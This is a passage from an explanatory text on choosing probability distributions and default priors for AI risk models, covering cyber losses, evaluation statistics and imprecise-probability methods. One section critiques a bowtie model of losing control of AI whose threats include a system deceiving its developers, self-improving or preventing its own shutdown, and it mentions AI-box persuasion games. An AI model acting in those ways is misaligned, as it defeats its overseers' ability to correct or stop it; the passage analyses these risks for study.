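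The flat distribution has the highest mean and the lowest extreme losses. It makes a $9 million loss as likely as a $1 million loss, which raises the average, and it excludes any loss above $10 million. An analyst who chooses it to be cautious therefore gets a high expected loss but leaves out catastrophic losses entirely.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given loss falls more slowly than an exponential curve as the loss grows. The lognormal is mildly heavy-tailed, and about 40% of its mean comes from the 5% of attacks that cost more than $10 million. A set of twenty records will include none of those attacks about 36% of the time, and the remaining attacks average only about $1.7 million.

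*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) estimated the tail exponent of 1.24 from real data on cyber damages. It fitted a lognormal to ordinary losses, a generalised Pareto to the largest ones and a bridging piece between them. The variance is infinite when the exponent is below 2, so the sample average converges very slowly, and the mean is infinite too when the exponent is 1 or less.

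Other shapes fit other datasets better. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), the lognormal fitted the losses better than the generalised Pareto. For malicious data breaches, it was the only one of seven families that a statistical test didn't reject. In *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), the generalised Pareto fitted best, with a reported index of 0.19. If that is the tail exponent, the mean loss is infinite, so a yearly harm can't be calculated.

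*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that a lognormal tail and a power law with a maximum fit the sizes of hacks since 2014 too similarly for the data to distinguish them. Only the power law sets a largest possible breach, which must exist because the number of accounts in the world is finite. More curve-fitting may not settle which tail to use, so an analyst has to choose partly by reasoning about what could limit the size of a loss.

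SaferAI's cyber models use PERT for losses as well as for counts. Murray and colleagues mention the gamma and lognormal as options for costs but don't use them, to keep the method simple and uniform. Two of their reasons for using the beta for probabilities don't apply to losses and counts. Its limits keep a probability between 0 and 1, but limits on a loss can exclude values that could occur. The beta is also easy to update only for success rates. For a count of random events, the gamma is the family that is as easy to update.

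They recommend modelling tail risks separately, because their own estimates cover only the uncertainty about the average loss and so probably understate total risk when losses are heavy-tailed. The size of the error depends on whether the experts allowed for rare disasters when they estimated the average. If they did, the expected yearly harm may be about right, and only the estimated chance of a terrible year is too low. If they pictured an ordinary attack, the estimate of expected harm is too low as well. The questions would have to mention rare disasters explicitly to rule out this second case.

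### Hard limits in a model of losing control

A bowtie model from June 2026 shows how much hard limits can exclude. It estimates the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. A bowtie diagram has the feared event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with safety barriers between them. This one has six threats, such as an AI system that repeatedly improves itself, deceives its developers or prevents its own shutdown. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers that may fail.

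For self-improvement, the most likely values are a 15% chance that the threat arises and failure rates of 60% for containment, 40% for limits on computing power and 45% for alignment techniques (methods for making an AI system pursue the intended goals). Multiplying these gives 1.6%. Doing the same for the other five threats and adding all six results gives 12.4%. The modellers then gave every input a triangular distribution and ran 1,000 draws. The median total was 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

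The evidence for the inputs is much weaker than this narrow interval suggests. The modellers drew on books, papers, policy reports and expert surveys, but they note that many of the figures appear in no source and are their own inferences. For example, they based the 50% to 70% failure rate for containment partly on informal games in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. Every barrier has a range of exactly ten percentage points on either side of its most likely value. This looks like a convention, since the evidence on such different barriers is unlikely to be equally uncertain.

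Triangular distributions stop at their limits, so we can calculate the most extreme results the model allows. With every threat and barrier at its lower limit, the probability of losing control is 4.3%. With all of them at the upper limit, it is 30.1%. The modellers compare their result with expert estimates that run from 5% to 80%. Most of that range is above the model's maximum, so taking more draws could not reproduce it.

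The limits also exclude the case that worries many researchers most, an AI system capable enough to defeat all the barriers. If every barrier were certain to fail, the model's threat probabilities would add up to 89%. If such a system had a one-in-ten chance of existing, and the most likely values applied otherwise, the total would be about 20%, well outside the published interval.

The interval is also narrow because the simulation draws each input independently, so high and low values mostly cancel out. When the modellers moved the six threat probabilities together from their lower to their upper limits, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%. The narrow interval mainly reflects their choice of narrow, independent inputs, although they describe it as a sign of consistency.

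The other main result, an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, includes the probability of losing control as a factor, so it is not evidence that a loss of control would be mild. The modellers nevertheless describe it as the severity once control is lost, and take it as a sign that safeguards would limit the damage. Without that factor, the most likely values give about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds the six consequences together.

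### Borrowing a shape from something similar

When an AI system is new, there may be good data on whatever it replaces. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) proposes starting from a "lookalike" distribution taken from a comparable process. The analyst can keep this distribution for most cases and add a small probability of drawing from a heavy-tailed one, to allow for rare failures specific to AI. Alternatively, the analyst can start with the borrowed distribution unchanged, refit it as data on the AI system arrive, and switch to another family of distributions if statistical tests show a poor fit.

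Perrier illustrates this with an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Human pickers take 10 time units on average. AI-driven robots take 8, with a 2% chance of a much longer delay. In one simulation with AI at all three stages, the mean total falls from 13.0 to 11.8 and the 95th percentile falls from 42.8 to 30.6, but the average of the worst 5% of outcomes rises from 50.5 to 63.1. The example shows that a system can look safer on the mean and the 95th percentile while its worst failures get worse. It isn't evidence about real AI systems, because Perrier chose the parameters.

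One of the added tails doesn't work as Perrier intends. For the AI forecaster, ordinary errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and 2% of errors come from a lognormal meant to represent extreme mistakes. But the lognormal has a mean of only 3.7 and a 99th percentile of about 17, so most of the "extreme" errors are smaller than a typical ordinary one. Whether a heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values in a model depends on its parameters, which need to be checked against the scale of the other numbers.

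Asking what produces the numbers in each case helps to judge whether an analogy holds. The loss from a ransomware attack depends largely on the victim's size, backups and insurance. AI help for the attacker leaves these mostly unchanged, so past losses are a reasonable starting point for estimating the loss per attack. Past data are a worse guide to the number of attacks, because criminals' labour used to limit that number and AI can replace some of that labour.

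Shared causes are a common reason for an analogy to fail. Mechanical robots wear out at different times, but a thousand copies of one AI system can all make the same mistake on the same day. Data on mechanical breakdowns would then give a reasonable estimate of the average number of failures per day, but a far too low estimate for the worst day.

Perrier's goodness-of-fit tests can eventually catch a bad analogy, but they are slow to detect errors in the tail. If an AI system fails badly in 2% of runs, an analyst needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of two that Perrier suggests, measures the largest gap between the observed and assumed cumulative curves. A 2% tail can produce a gap of at most two percentage points, and a gap that small becomes significant only after roughly 4,600 runs. The other test, Anderson–Darling,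 is a better choice here because it gives more weight to the tails. Passing either test after a few hundred runs provides little evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

### Checks for a reviewer

Touzet and colleagues warn that a Monte Carlo simulation with poor input distributions produces poor results, however many draws it uses. A reviewer can test a chosen shape without rerunning the simulation:

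1. Read the percentiles and the peak back from the fitted curve and show them to the expert. Someone who said 50% for execution may not accept a curve that peaks at 63%.
2. Ask what enforces each limit. Arithmetic keeps a probability below 100%, but nothing similar keeps the number of attacking groups below 1,000. A single recorded case outside a limit is enough to reject it.
3. Turn the tail into a frequency. With 315 successful attacks a year, the power-law tail implies a loss above $235 million about once every three years. That is hard to believe for small and medium-sized firms, many of which are worth far less, so a tail estimated from firms of all sizes would need a maximum here.
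4. Work out how much of the mean comes from beyond the expert's highest figure. It is about 40% for the lognormal and 62% with the power-law tail. At such levels the mean depends heavily on losses about which the expert gave no information, and the analyst needs separate evidence on them.
5. Fit a second family to the same figures and see whether the decision changes. If a regulator would accept a mean yearly harm of up to $1 billion, the gamma and lognormal curves in the table above would pass and the other three would fail.

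## Choosing a default when there are no data

Some inputs lack even the rough range that every curve in the previous section started from, because nobody keeps records and no expert will commit to a figure. The analyst still has to enter a distribution. A Monte Carlo simulation needs one to draw from, and the Bayesian networks that Jackson and colleagues propose need a prior for every root node (a node with no arrows leading into it) before they can calculate anything. A flat default is a flat distribution that the analyst enters for lack of anything better.

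### Indifference and maximum entropy

The oldest argument for a flat default comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He argued that if we know of no reason to expect one case more than another, we should treat the cases as equally probable. The economist John Maynard Keynes named this the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). For an unknown success rate, the principle gives a flat distribution from 0 to 100%.

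Laplace also worked out how to update such a prior with data. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A flat prior therefore has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a run of successes with a single failure. After nine successes and one failure, the chance of another success is 10/12, or 83%.

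The American physicist Edwin Jaynes gave a different argument for flat distributions in 1957. He measured how spread out a distribution is by its entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over all possible outcomes. His rule is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy of those that fit what the analyst knows, because any other would include information the analyst doesn't have. For example, one variable in Jackson and colleagues' phishing case study, how much AI has increased the volume of attacks, has four possible states. Giving each state a probability of 25% yields an entropy of 1.39, the highest possible, while giving one state 70% and the others 10% each yields 0.94.

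When the analyst knows more, the rule no longer gives a flat distribution. If an analyst knows only that the loss per ransomware attack is positive and averages $1 million, maximum entropy gives an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, about one loss in 22,000 exceeds $10 million, so the example model's 315 successes a year would produce such a loss about once in 70 years. The real cyber losses in the previous section have much heavier tails. The rule uses only the constraints it is given, so it can't correct for a missing one.

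### Why AI evaluators use flat priors

People also defend flat priors on the practical grounds that readers can immediately see what the analyst assumed, that the arithmetic is easy, and that data soon outweigh the assumption. Documented examples are easiest to find in the statistics of AI evaluation, where the unknown is usually the share of tasks a system can solve.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend a flat prior for calculating error bars on small benchmarks, so that the error bars depend on the benchmark results rather than on expectations about the system. They add that a more specific prior is often hard to justify, and that evaluators rarely have prior information reliable enough to make one worthwhile.

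They tested this on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions by counting how often each kind of interval contained the true success rate. With 100 questions, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, while the intervals based on a flat prior contained it about 95% of the time. The second result is weak evidence for the flat prior, because the simulation drew the true rates from that same flat distribution, which guarantees the right coverage on average. A more informative check used systems that were likely to do very well or very badly, and there the flat prior generally did no worse than the usual formula, and often did better.

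Another reason to use a flat prior, given in *Don't Pass@k* (2025), is that it doesn't change the ranking of AI systems by average accuracy. Systems that solve 9 and 10 tasks out of 10 get estimates of 83% and 92% instead of 90% and 100%, but they stay in the same order. This is a good reason to use a flat prior for a leaderboard, but not for a risk model, because a risk model multiplies the values themselves.

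Some authors justify flat priors mainly by custom. *LLM-Prior* (2025) used a language model to turn verbal descriptions into priors. Given a description of total ignorance, the model produced a flat prior, which the paper calls "the correct and standard choice". Renda and colleagues, by contrast, call flat priors "naïve" and use them only to build the simple estimates against which they compare language models.

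Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that data soon outweigh a prior, in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*. They predict how often an AI system will succeed on a benchmark from at most 31 of its results there. Their prior counts as much as two observations, and they set its mean from 17.7 million results on other benchmarks. After *n* results, the prior has 2/(*n* + 2) of the weight, which is 6.1% when *n* is 31. At that weight, moving the prior mean from 10% to 90% changes the prediction by less than five percentage points.

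They also replayed the same results with other prior means. A mean of 50% with a weight of two observations is the flat prior. They measured errors by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Averaged over stages from no results to 31, the flat prior scored 0.1996 and the informed prior, based on millions of results, scored 0.2003. The difference is too small to mean much, especially as the team had tuned its method on the same data. In more than half of the cases, the informed prior was only a general average close to 50%.

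The choice mattered much more in the early stages. Starting from a mean of 10% raised the average score to 0.242, but this default had almost caught up after 31 results. Many inputs to a risk model never get past the first stage, because nobody observes any outcomes for them.

Rare events are another exception. If one of 100 attempts succeeds, a flat prior gives an estimate of 2/102, or nearly 2%, because it in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. The imaginary success counts as much as the real one, but it would hardly matter if there were 50 real successes.

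### Flat on which scale?

A distribution that is flat on one scale may not be flat on another. A standard example, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm. If the side length has a flat distribution, the probability that it is below 1 cm is 1/2. Cubes with sides below 1 cm have volumes below 1 cm³, and the possible volumes run from 0 to 8 cm³, so if the volume has a flat distribution instead, the probability of the same event is 1/8. The analyst knows equally little in both cases, so the principle of indifference supports both answers.

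Risk models have the same problem whenever an analyst could measure an input in more than one way. Suppose we know only that each group in the example model makes between 1 and 100 attempts a year. This is the same as saying that the average time between attempts is between 0.01 and 1 year.

| Flat in | Mean attempts per year | Chance of fewer than 10 | Mean yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50.5 | 9% | $1.59 billion |
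| The logarithm of either quantity | 21.5 | 50% | $677 million |
| Time between attempts | 4.7 | 91% | $147 million |

The highest result is about eleven times the lowest, and no evidence separates them.

The difference can be larger still for a small probability. If all we know is that the probability lies between one in a million and 1, a flat distribution has a mean of 0.5 and puts only 1% of its weight below 0.01. A distribution that is flat in the logarithm of the probability has a mean of 0.072 and a median of 0.001, and it puts two thirds of its weight below 0.01. Using a flat distribution by default therefore amounts to a strong claim that the danger is not remote, even when it may be.

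Whether a flat prior is wide enough also depends on the units. For quantities other than proportions, Renda and colleagues' flat prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100,000, or a standard deviation of about 316. That is wide for a person's weight in kilograms, but using it for a yearly salary in dollars would make a salary below $1,000 almost certain.

Lists of categories raise the same difficulty. An analyst who treats "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable" risk as equally likely gives "intolerable" a probability of 25%. If the list has only "tolerable" and "intolerable", that probability rises to 50%.

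Keynes knew of this objection and restricted the principle to alternatives that we can't divide further into alternatives of the same kind. This works for the faces of a die, but any interval of a continuous quantity can be divided again. Maximum entropy has the same problem, because the entropy of a continuous distribution also changes with the scale. Jaynes accepted that the analyst has to supply a reference distribution first, which again means choosing a default without data.

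### Flat inputs in chains and alternatives

Even when everyone agrees on the scale, flat input distributions rarely produce a flat distribution for the result. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) gives an example from astronomy. Flat priors on the underlying probabilities did not make every number of positive detections equally likely, and neither did the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative. The paper therefore constructs a prior that is flat over the outcomes of the search.

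In an AI risk model, the effect depends on how the steps fit together. Murray and colleagues distinguish three arrangements:

- The attacker needs every step, such as getting into a system and then running code there. The probabilities multiply.
- Any one of several routes is enough, and the attacker may try them all, such as tricking an employee and exploiting a software flaw. The probability of success is 1 minus the product of the routes' failure probabilities.
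- Any one route is enough, but choosing it rules out the others. An attacker who smuggles data out through a hidden network channel may be unable to use an insider with a USB stick as well, because of the risk of exposure.

The table shows the example model's results when each probability has a flat distribution and is independent of the others, assuming 1,000 attempts and $1 million per success.

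| Arrangement | Mean chance of success | Mean yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.5 | $500 million |
| Three required steps | 0.125 | $125 million |
| Twelve required steps | 0.00024 | $0.24 million |
| Three routes, attacker tries all | 0.875 | $875 million |
| Three routes, attacker picks one at random | 0.5 | $500 million |
| Three routes, attacker picks the best | 0.75 | $750 million |

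With flat defaults for *k* required steps, the mean of the product of their probabilities is 1/2^*k*. Replacing the example model's three step probabilities with flat defaults therefore cuts the estimated yearly harm from $315 million to $125 million. An analyst who chose flat defaults to be cautious would get less than half the original estimate. With these defaults, 90% of results fall between about $2 million and $441 million, but only 11% exceed $315 million.

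A flat default has a mean of 50%, so it lowers the estimated risk when the true probability of a required step is higher than that, as with privilege escalation and collection, and raises it when the true probability is lower. In the invented bioterrorism calculation from earlier, 5% of would-be attackers could make the pathogen. Replacing that 5% with a flat default would multiply the estimated risk by ten.

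The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the attack. Murray and colleagues' small steps make sense when experts supply the numbers. With flat defaults, splitting one step into two cuts the mean risk in half, although nothing about the attack has changed. An analyst who had no idea whether a whole attack would succeed, and so put its mean probability of success at 50%, would need a mean of 79% for each of three independent steps, or 94% for each of twelve.

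Safeguards can look better than they are for the same reason. Suppose a developer adds an untested safeguard, and an analyst uses a flat default distribution for its chance of failing. The estimated mean risk then falls by half. Three such safeguards would cut it by 87.5%, even though there is no evidence that any of them work.

Using a flat default for only one side of a comparison with and without AI can distort the result. Suppose collection is 90% without AI, based on records, but nobody has estimated it with AI, so the analyst enters a flat default averaging 50% for that case. The yearly harm is then $175 million with AI and $315 million without, so AI seems to prevent $140 million of harm. When there are no data on the AI case, starting from the known baseline makes more sense than starting from 50%.

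All these products assume independence. Paté-Cornell warns that this assumption can make failures look much less likely than they are. If the attacker's skill gave all three steps the same unknown success rate, with a flat distribution from 0 to 1, the mean chance of success would be 25% instead of 12.5%.

### Jeffreys and log-flat priors

Harold Jeffreys devised a rule that gives the same answer on every scale. It makes the probability density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well the expected kind of data can distinguish nearby values. For a success rate, this gives a beta distribution with α = β = ½. The distribution is U-shaped, with 6.4% of its probability below a rate of 1%, compared with 1% for a flat distribution.

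A Jeffreys prior suits a success rate or an event rate that data will soon update, but it is less useful when no data are coming. For a success rate, its mean is still 50%, so multiplying the means for three required steps still gives 12.5%. For an event rate with no upper limit, its density is proportional to 1/√rate and its total probability is infinite, so a simulation can't draw from it until some data have arrived.

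Engineers disagree about how neutral the Jeffreys prior is. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reviews ways to reduce the test driving that automated cars need. A Jeffreys prior on the failure rate reduces the required distance, but the paper objects that it gives more weight to rates near zero than a flat prior does, which contradicts the principle of indifference. This objection is weak in theory, since a prior that is flat in the failure rate isn't flat in the distance between failures. The practical concern is still sound, because a developer shouldn't be able to drive fewer test kilometres just by changing the prior. The paper concludes that Bayesian statistics alone don't justify the reduction.

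When even the order of magnitude is unknown, a log-flat prior is often more suitable. It gives equal probability to each factor of ten, such as 1 to 10 attempts and 10 to 100 attempts. It also gives the same answer whether the estimate uses a rate or the time between events. However, it needs a lower limit above zero, and the results depend on that limit. Moving it from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the mean of a probability from 7.2% to 4.8% and the median from 0.1% to 0.003%. Log-flat priors also understate the success rate of long chains of steps more than flat priors do. Three required steps, each log-flat from one in a million to 1, have a mean success rate of 0.04%.

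### Priors that include a little knowledge

Even without data, analysts rarely know nothing about a quantity. A weakly informative prior uses what they know to exclude absurd values and make extreme ones less likely, but otherwise stays broad. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026), which aims to reduce the cost of testing, gives every AI system's accuracy a normal distribution with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Centering the distribution at 50% favors neither low nor high accuracy. However, it puts about 0.6% of the probability below 0% and another 0.6% above 100%. A risk model should avoid these impossible values, and a beta distribution with α = β = 2.6 does so with the same mean and about the same standard deviation. This prior carries about as much weight as five observations.

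The same paper tests a version that chooses among four priors according to how hard the benchmark is. In the experiments, the choice was based on average scores from the test results themselves. The paper notes that a real user would have to estimate the difficulty from related tasks or a separate sample. The same caution applies to risk models, because an analyst who sets a prior from some data and then updates it with the same data counts them twice.

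The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NUREG/CR-6823, 2003) describes a prior for the common case in which an analyst has a rough average and little else. To construct this "constrained noninformative prior", the analyst fixes the mean and maximizes entropy relative to the Jeffreys prior. For an event rate, this gives a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of ½.

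Suppose the 10 attempts per group in the example model are only a rough average. The constrained prior then has a 90% range from 0.04 to 38 attempts. The mean yearly harm stays at $315 million, but the 90% range for yearly harm runs from about $1 million to $1.2 billion. Data quickly change the estimate of attempts. If we watched one group for a year and counted 20 attempts, the mean for that group would rise from 10 to 19.5.

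This prior seems the best general-purpose default for a risk model when a defensible mean exists. It avoids the automatic drop to 50% per step, and it doesn't depend on whether the analyst thinks in rates or in times. But if the mean is a guess, the wide spread around it makes the prior look more modest than it is, because the expected harm depends entirely on that guess.

### Deliberately pessimistic placeholders

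An analyst can also use a deliberately pessimistic value, as the paper on cheaper testing does for the random variation in test results. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed ¼, so the paper uses ¼ wherever *p* is unknown. This may overstate the variation but can't understate it.

A pessimistic default can also make a result useless. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two success rates, always gives intervals that are wide enough, but with little data they are much too wide. Bowyer and colleagues explain that the test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis that starts by assuming one AI system always succeeds and the other always fails.

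Pessimistic placeholders are good for screening. If all three steps in the example model always succeeded, the yearly harm would be $1 billion. A decision-maker who could accept that harm needs no better estimate, but one who couldn't has learned little, because the figure is an upper limit for these attempts and losses. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale on which a worst case is level 1, a plausible upper bound is level 2, a best estimate is level 3, and a full distribution of losses is level 4 or 5. Putting a worst case into one input of a level 4 model produces a result that mixes levels, and the analyst should say so.

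Which default is pessimistic also depends on the question. If an analyst sets a step's probability of success to 100% without AI, AI can't raise it, so the calculated uplift from that step is zero or less. To be pessimistic about uplift, the analyst has to choose a low probability without AI and a high one with it.

### Working back from the decision

Some inputs without data don't need a distribution. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the probability of an AI catastrophe into four components and finds no precedents from which to estimate them. It sets out illustrative scenarios, then examines the highest probability of catastrophe that a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth.

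The same approach works for the example model. With execution at 50% and privilege escalation at 70%, the yearly harm is $350 million multiplied by the collection rate. If the limit for acceptable harm is $500 million, the harm stays below it at any collection rate, so the default doesn't affect the decision. If the limit is $200 million, the decision depends on whether collection succeeds more than 57% of the time. An expert who refuses to give a whole distribution may be willing to say whether it does.

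### How to choose and label a default

1. Check that the data are really missing. Paté-Cornell lists surrogate data, tests, engineering models and expert opinion as substitutes for direct statistics. The designers of the first nuclear power plants, for example, drew on experience with the US Navy's submarine reactors.
2. Write down what is known, including hard limits, a rough mean and whether the uncertainty covers a few percentage points or several orders of magnitude.
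3. Find out what the input does in the model. It may be a required step, one of several routes, a safeguard or part of the baseline without AI. Work out which direction raises the risk.
4. Pick the default that fits. Use a constrained prior if there is a defensible mean, a weakly informative one if only extreme values are implausible, and a log-flat one if the order of magnitude is unknown. A Jeffreys or flat prior is reasonable for a success rate that dozens of observations will soon update. For screening, use a pessimistic placeholder.
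5. Run the model with all its defaults and look at the result before adding more evidence. If twelve flat steps imply one successful attack in 4,096 attempts and nobody on the team believes it, the defaults are wrong as a set, even if each looked harmless.
6. Try at least one other reasonable default, preferably on a different scale. If the decision changes, get evidence on that input or decline to settle on a single distribution.
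7. Label the default wherever the result appears, so that nobody later mistakes it for a finding.

If the example model had no figure for collection, the label could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Chance that collection succeeds after privilege escalation |
| Status | Default, with no data or expert judgement |
| Distribution | Flat from 0 to 100% |
| Reason for accepting it | Yearly harm stays below the $500 million limit at any value |
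| Mean yearly harm | $175 million |
| Yearly harm if collection always succeeds | $350 million |
| When to replace it | After 20 recorded attempts, when the default would keep 9% of the weight |

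## Using ranges of probabilities instead of one distribution

An analyst who can't defend any default distribution can carry a range of probabilities through the model instead. The argument for this is that using any single distribution, even a flat one, assumes knowledge the analyst lacks. With flat defaults for its three steps, the example model gives an 11% chance that yearly harm exceeds $315 million, a number that comes entirely from the flat shape. The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014), holds that beliefs should be no more definite than the evidence for them.

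Risk analysts have made similar complaints for decades. *Whereof one cannot speak*, by Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, lists missing input distributions as a major criticism of probabilistic risk assessment. Scott Ferson's *What Monte Carlo methods cannot do* (1996) argues that simulation handles variability well but can't represent partial ignorance if probabilities are interpreted as long-run frequencies. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that human extinction is too unlike past events for anyone to infer its probability from them, so estimates of AI existential risk lack the justification policymaking needs.

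Bayesians reply that a decision needs weights whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a safeguard would halve the yearly harm in the example model and cost $100 million a year. A government that cares only about expected cost should buy it if expected harm is above $200 million a year. Either choice implies a judgement about whether expected harm is above that figure, and refusing to give a probability only hides that judgement. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the forecasting researcher makes this point about congressional hearings on AI, where participants assume that the risks are big enough to matter for policy but rarely state the belief they start from.

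This reply is strong when someone has to decide now and the decision depends on the weights. But some decisions are the same across the whole range of probabilities, so nobody needs to invent weights to make them.

### Interval calculation

The simplest method gives each input a lower and an upper limit and nothing else. To multiply positive quantities, the analyst multiplies the lower limits together, then the upper ones. For the three steps in the example model:

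- 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.0375
- 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.7695

With 1,000 attempts and $1 million per success, this gives $37.5 million to $769.5 million, the same range as in the first section. The calculation doesn't treat the middle of the range as more likely than the ends. It also works whether or not the steps are independent, because any combination of values within the limits gives a result within the range.

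But because the limits are 5th and 95th percentiles, each step's true value has a 10% chance of lying outside them. The chance that at least one does is at most 30%, no matter how the steps depend on each other, so the range has at least a 70% chance of containing the true figure. A range guaranteed to contain it would need limits that the true values cannot fall outside. For a probability without data, those limits are 0 and 1, which gives a range of $0 to $1 billion.

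To subtract one harm estimate from another, an analyst has to simplify the formula before putting ranges into it. Suppose again that AI raises attempts per group from 10 to 15, so that harm with AI is between $56.25 million and $1,154.25 million. Subtracting the range for harm without AI as if the two ranges were unrelated gives an uplift anywhere from −$713 million to +$1,117 million. But the success rates are the same in both cases, so the uplift is exactly half the harm without AI, or $18.75 million to $384.75 million.

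### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, uses more of what the expert said. A cumulative distribution gives the probability that a quantity is at or below each value. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) defines a p-box as a lower and an upper bound on the cumulative distribution. A p-box allows any cumulative distribution that stays between these bounds.

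The expert's percentiles for execution give this box:

| Execution rate | Lowest cumulative probability | Highest cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| From 20% to just below 90% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| From 90% to 100% | 0.95 | 1 |

To find the lowest possible mean, we place the probability at the lowest rates the box allows: 5% at a rate of 0, 90% at a rate of 20% and 5% at a rate of 90%. This gives a mean of 22.5%. Placing the probability at the highest rates the box allows gives a mean of 87%. With the other steps at their most likely values, expected yearly harm lies between $142 million and $548 million.

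More information narrows the box. If the expert also accepts 50% as the median, the mean must lie between 36% and 69%, and expected harm between $227 million and $435 million. Ferson and colleagues note that even qualitative facts about a distribution's shape, such as symmetry or a single peak, can tighten the bounds considerably.

To combine p-boxes, the analyst divides each one into intervals and assigns each interval a probability. Execution becomes 0 to 20% with probability 0.05, 20 to 90% with probability 0.90, and 90 to 100% with probability 0.05. Dividing the other two steps into three intervals each gives 27 combinations. If the steps are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of its three intervals' probabilities, and multiplying the intervals themselves gives its range of harm.

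The probability that yearly harm exceeds $500 million is somewhere between 0.2% and 90%. Harm must exceed that amount in combinations with a total probability of only 0.2%, but it could do so in combinations with a total probability of 90%. A Monte Carlo simulation would report one number in that range, which would depend on the choice of curve.

### Belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory lets an analyst assign evidence to "harm or no harm" without dividing it between the two. For example, an analyst might judge that 0.2 of the evidence supports harm, 0.5 supports no harm and 0.3 is uncommitted. Belief in harm counts only the evidence for harm, so it is 0.2. Plausibility counts all the evidence that doesn't contradict harm, so it is 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.5. In general, the plausibility of an event is 1 minus the belief that it won't happen.

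Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wants AI risk analysts to use belief and plausibility. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) illustrates them with a six-sided die. We have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, and its plausibility is 4/6 because the three unseen sides might all have stars. Someone who must give a single probability might reasonably say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides seen.

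He would have experts express their views as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Two experts who both put the probability of AI-caused extinction at 25% might then turn out to disagree. One might hold [0.25, 0.75, 0], which means a well-understood one-in-four risk. The other might hold [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which means almost no evidence either way. To draw out such differences, he recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but add two questions:

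1. How certain are you that this risk will occur, or how strong is the evidence for it?
2. How certain are you that it will not occur, or how strong is the evidence against it?

These questions take little effort and would often be informative, but their answers are harder to interpret than they look. An AI catastrophe has nothing we can count the way we count the sides of a die, so it isn't clear what would make 0.2 a better answer than 0.3.

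Converting the answers back to a probability also takes a convention, and the result depends on which one is used, as it does with defaults. Lohn divides the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties, which gives 25% for the second expert above. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give 49.9%.

Combining experts raises a similar difficulty. Suppose expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B 20%, and both use the rest for certainty of no catastrophe. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the other weights to add up to 1, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. Lohn works through both rules for three readings of the same two experts:

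| What the other 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The same | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Belief varies about tenfold even though the two headline numbers stay the same. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If ten experts were each 15% certain and otherwise ignorant, their combined belief would be 1 − 0.85^10, or 80%, even if all ten had relied on the same article. When experts share evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric average, which would keep the combined belief at 15%.

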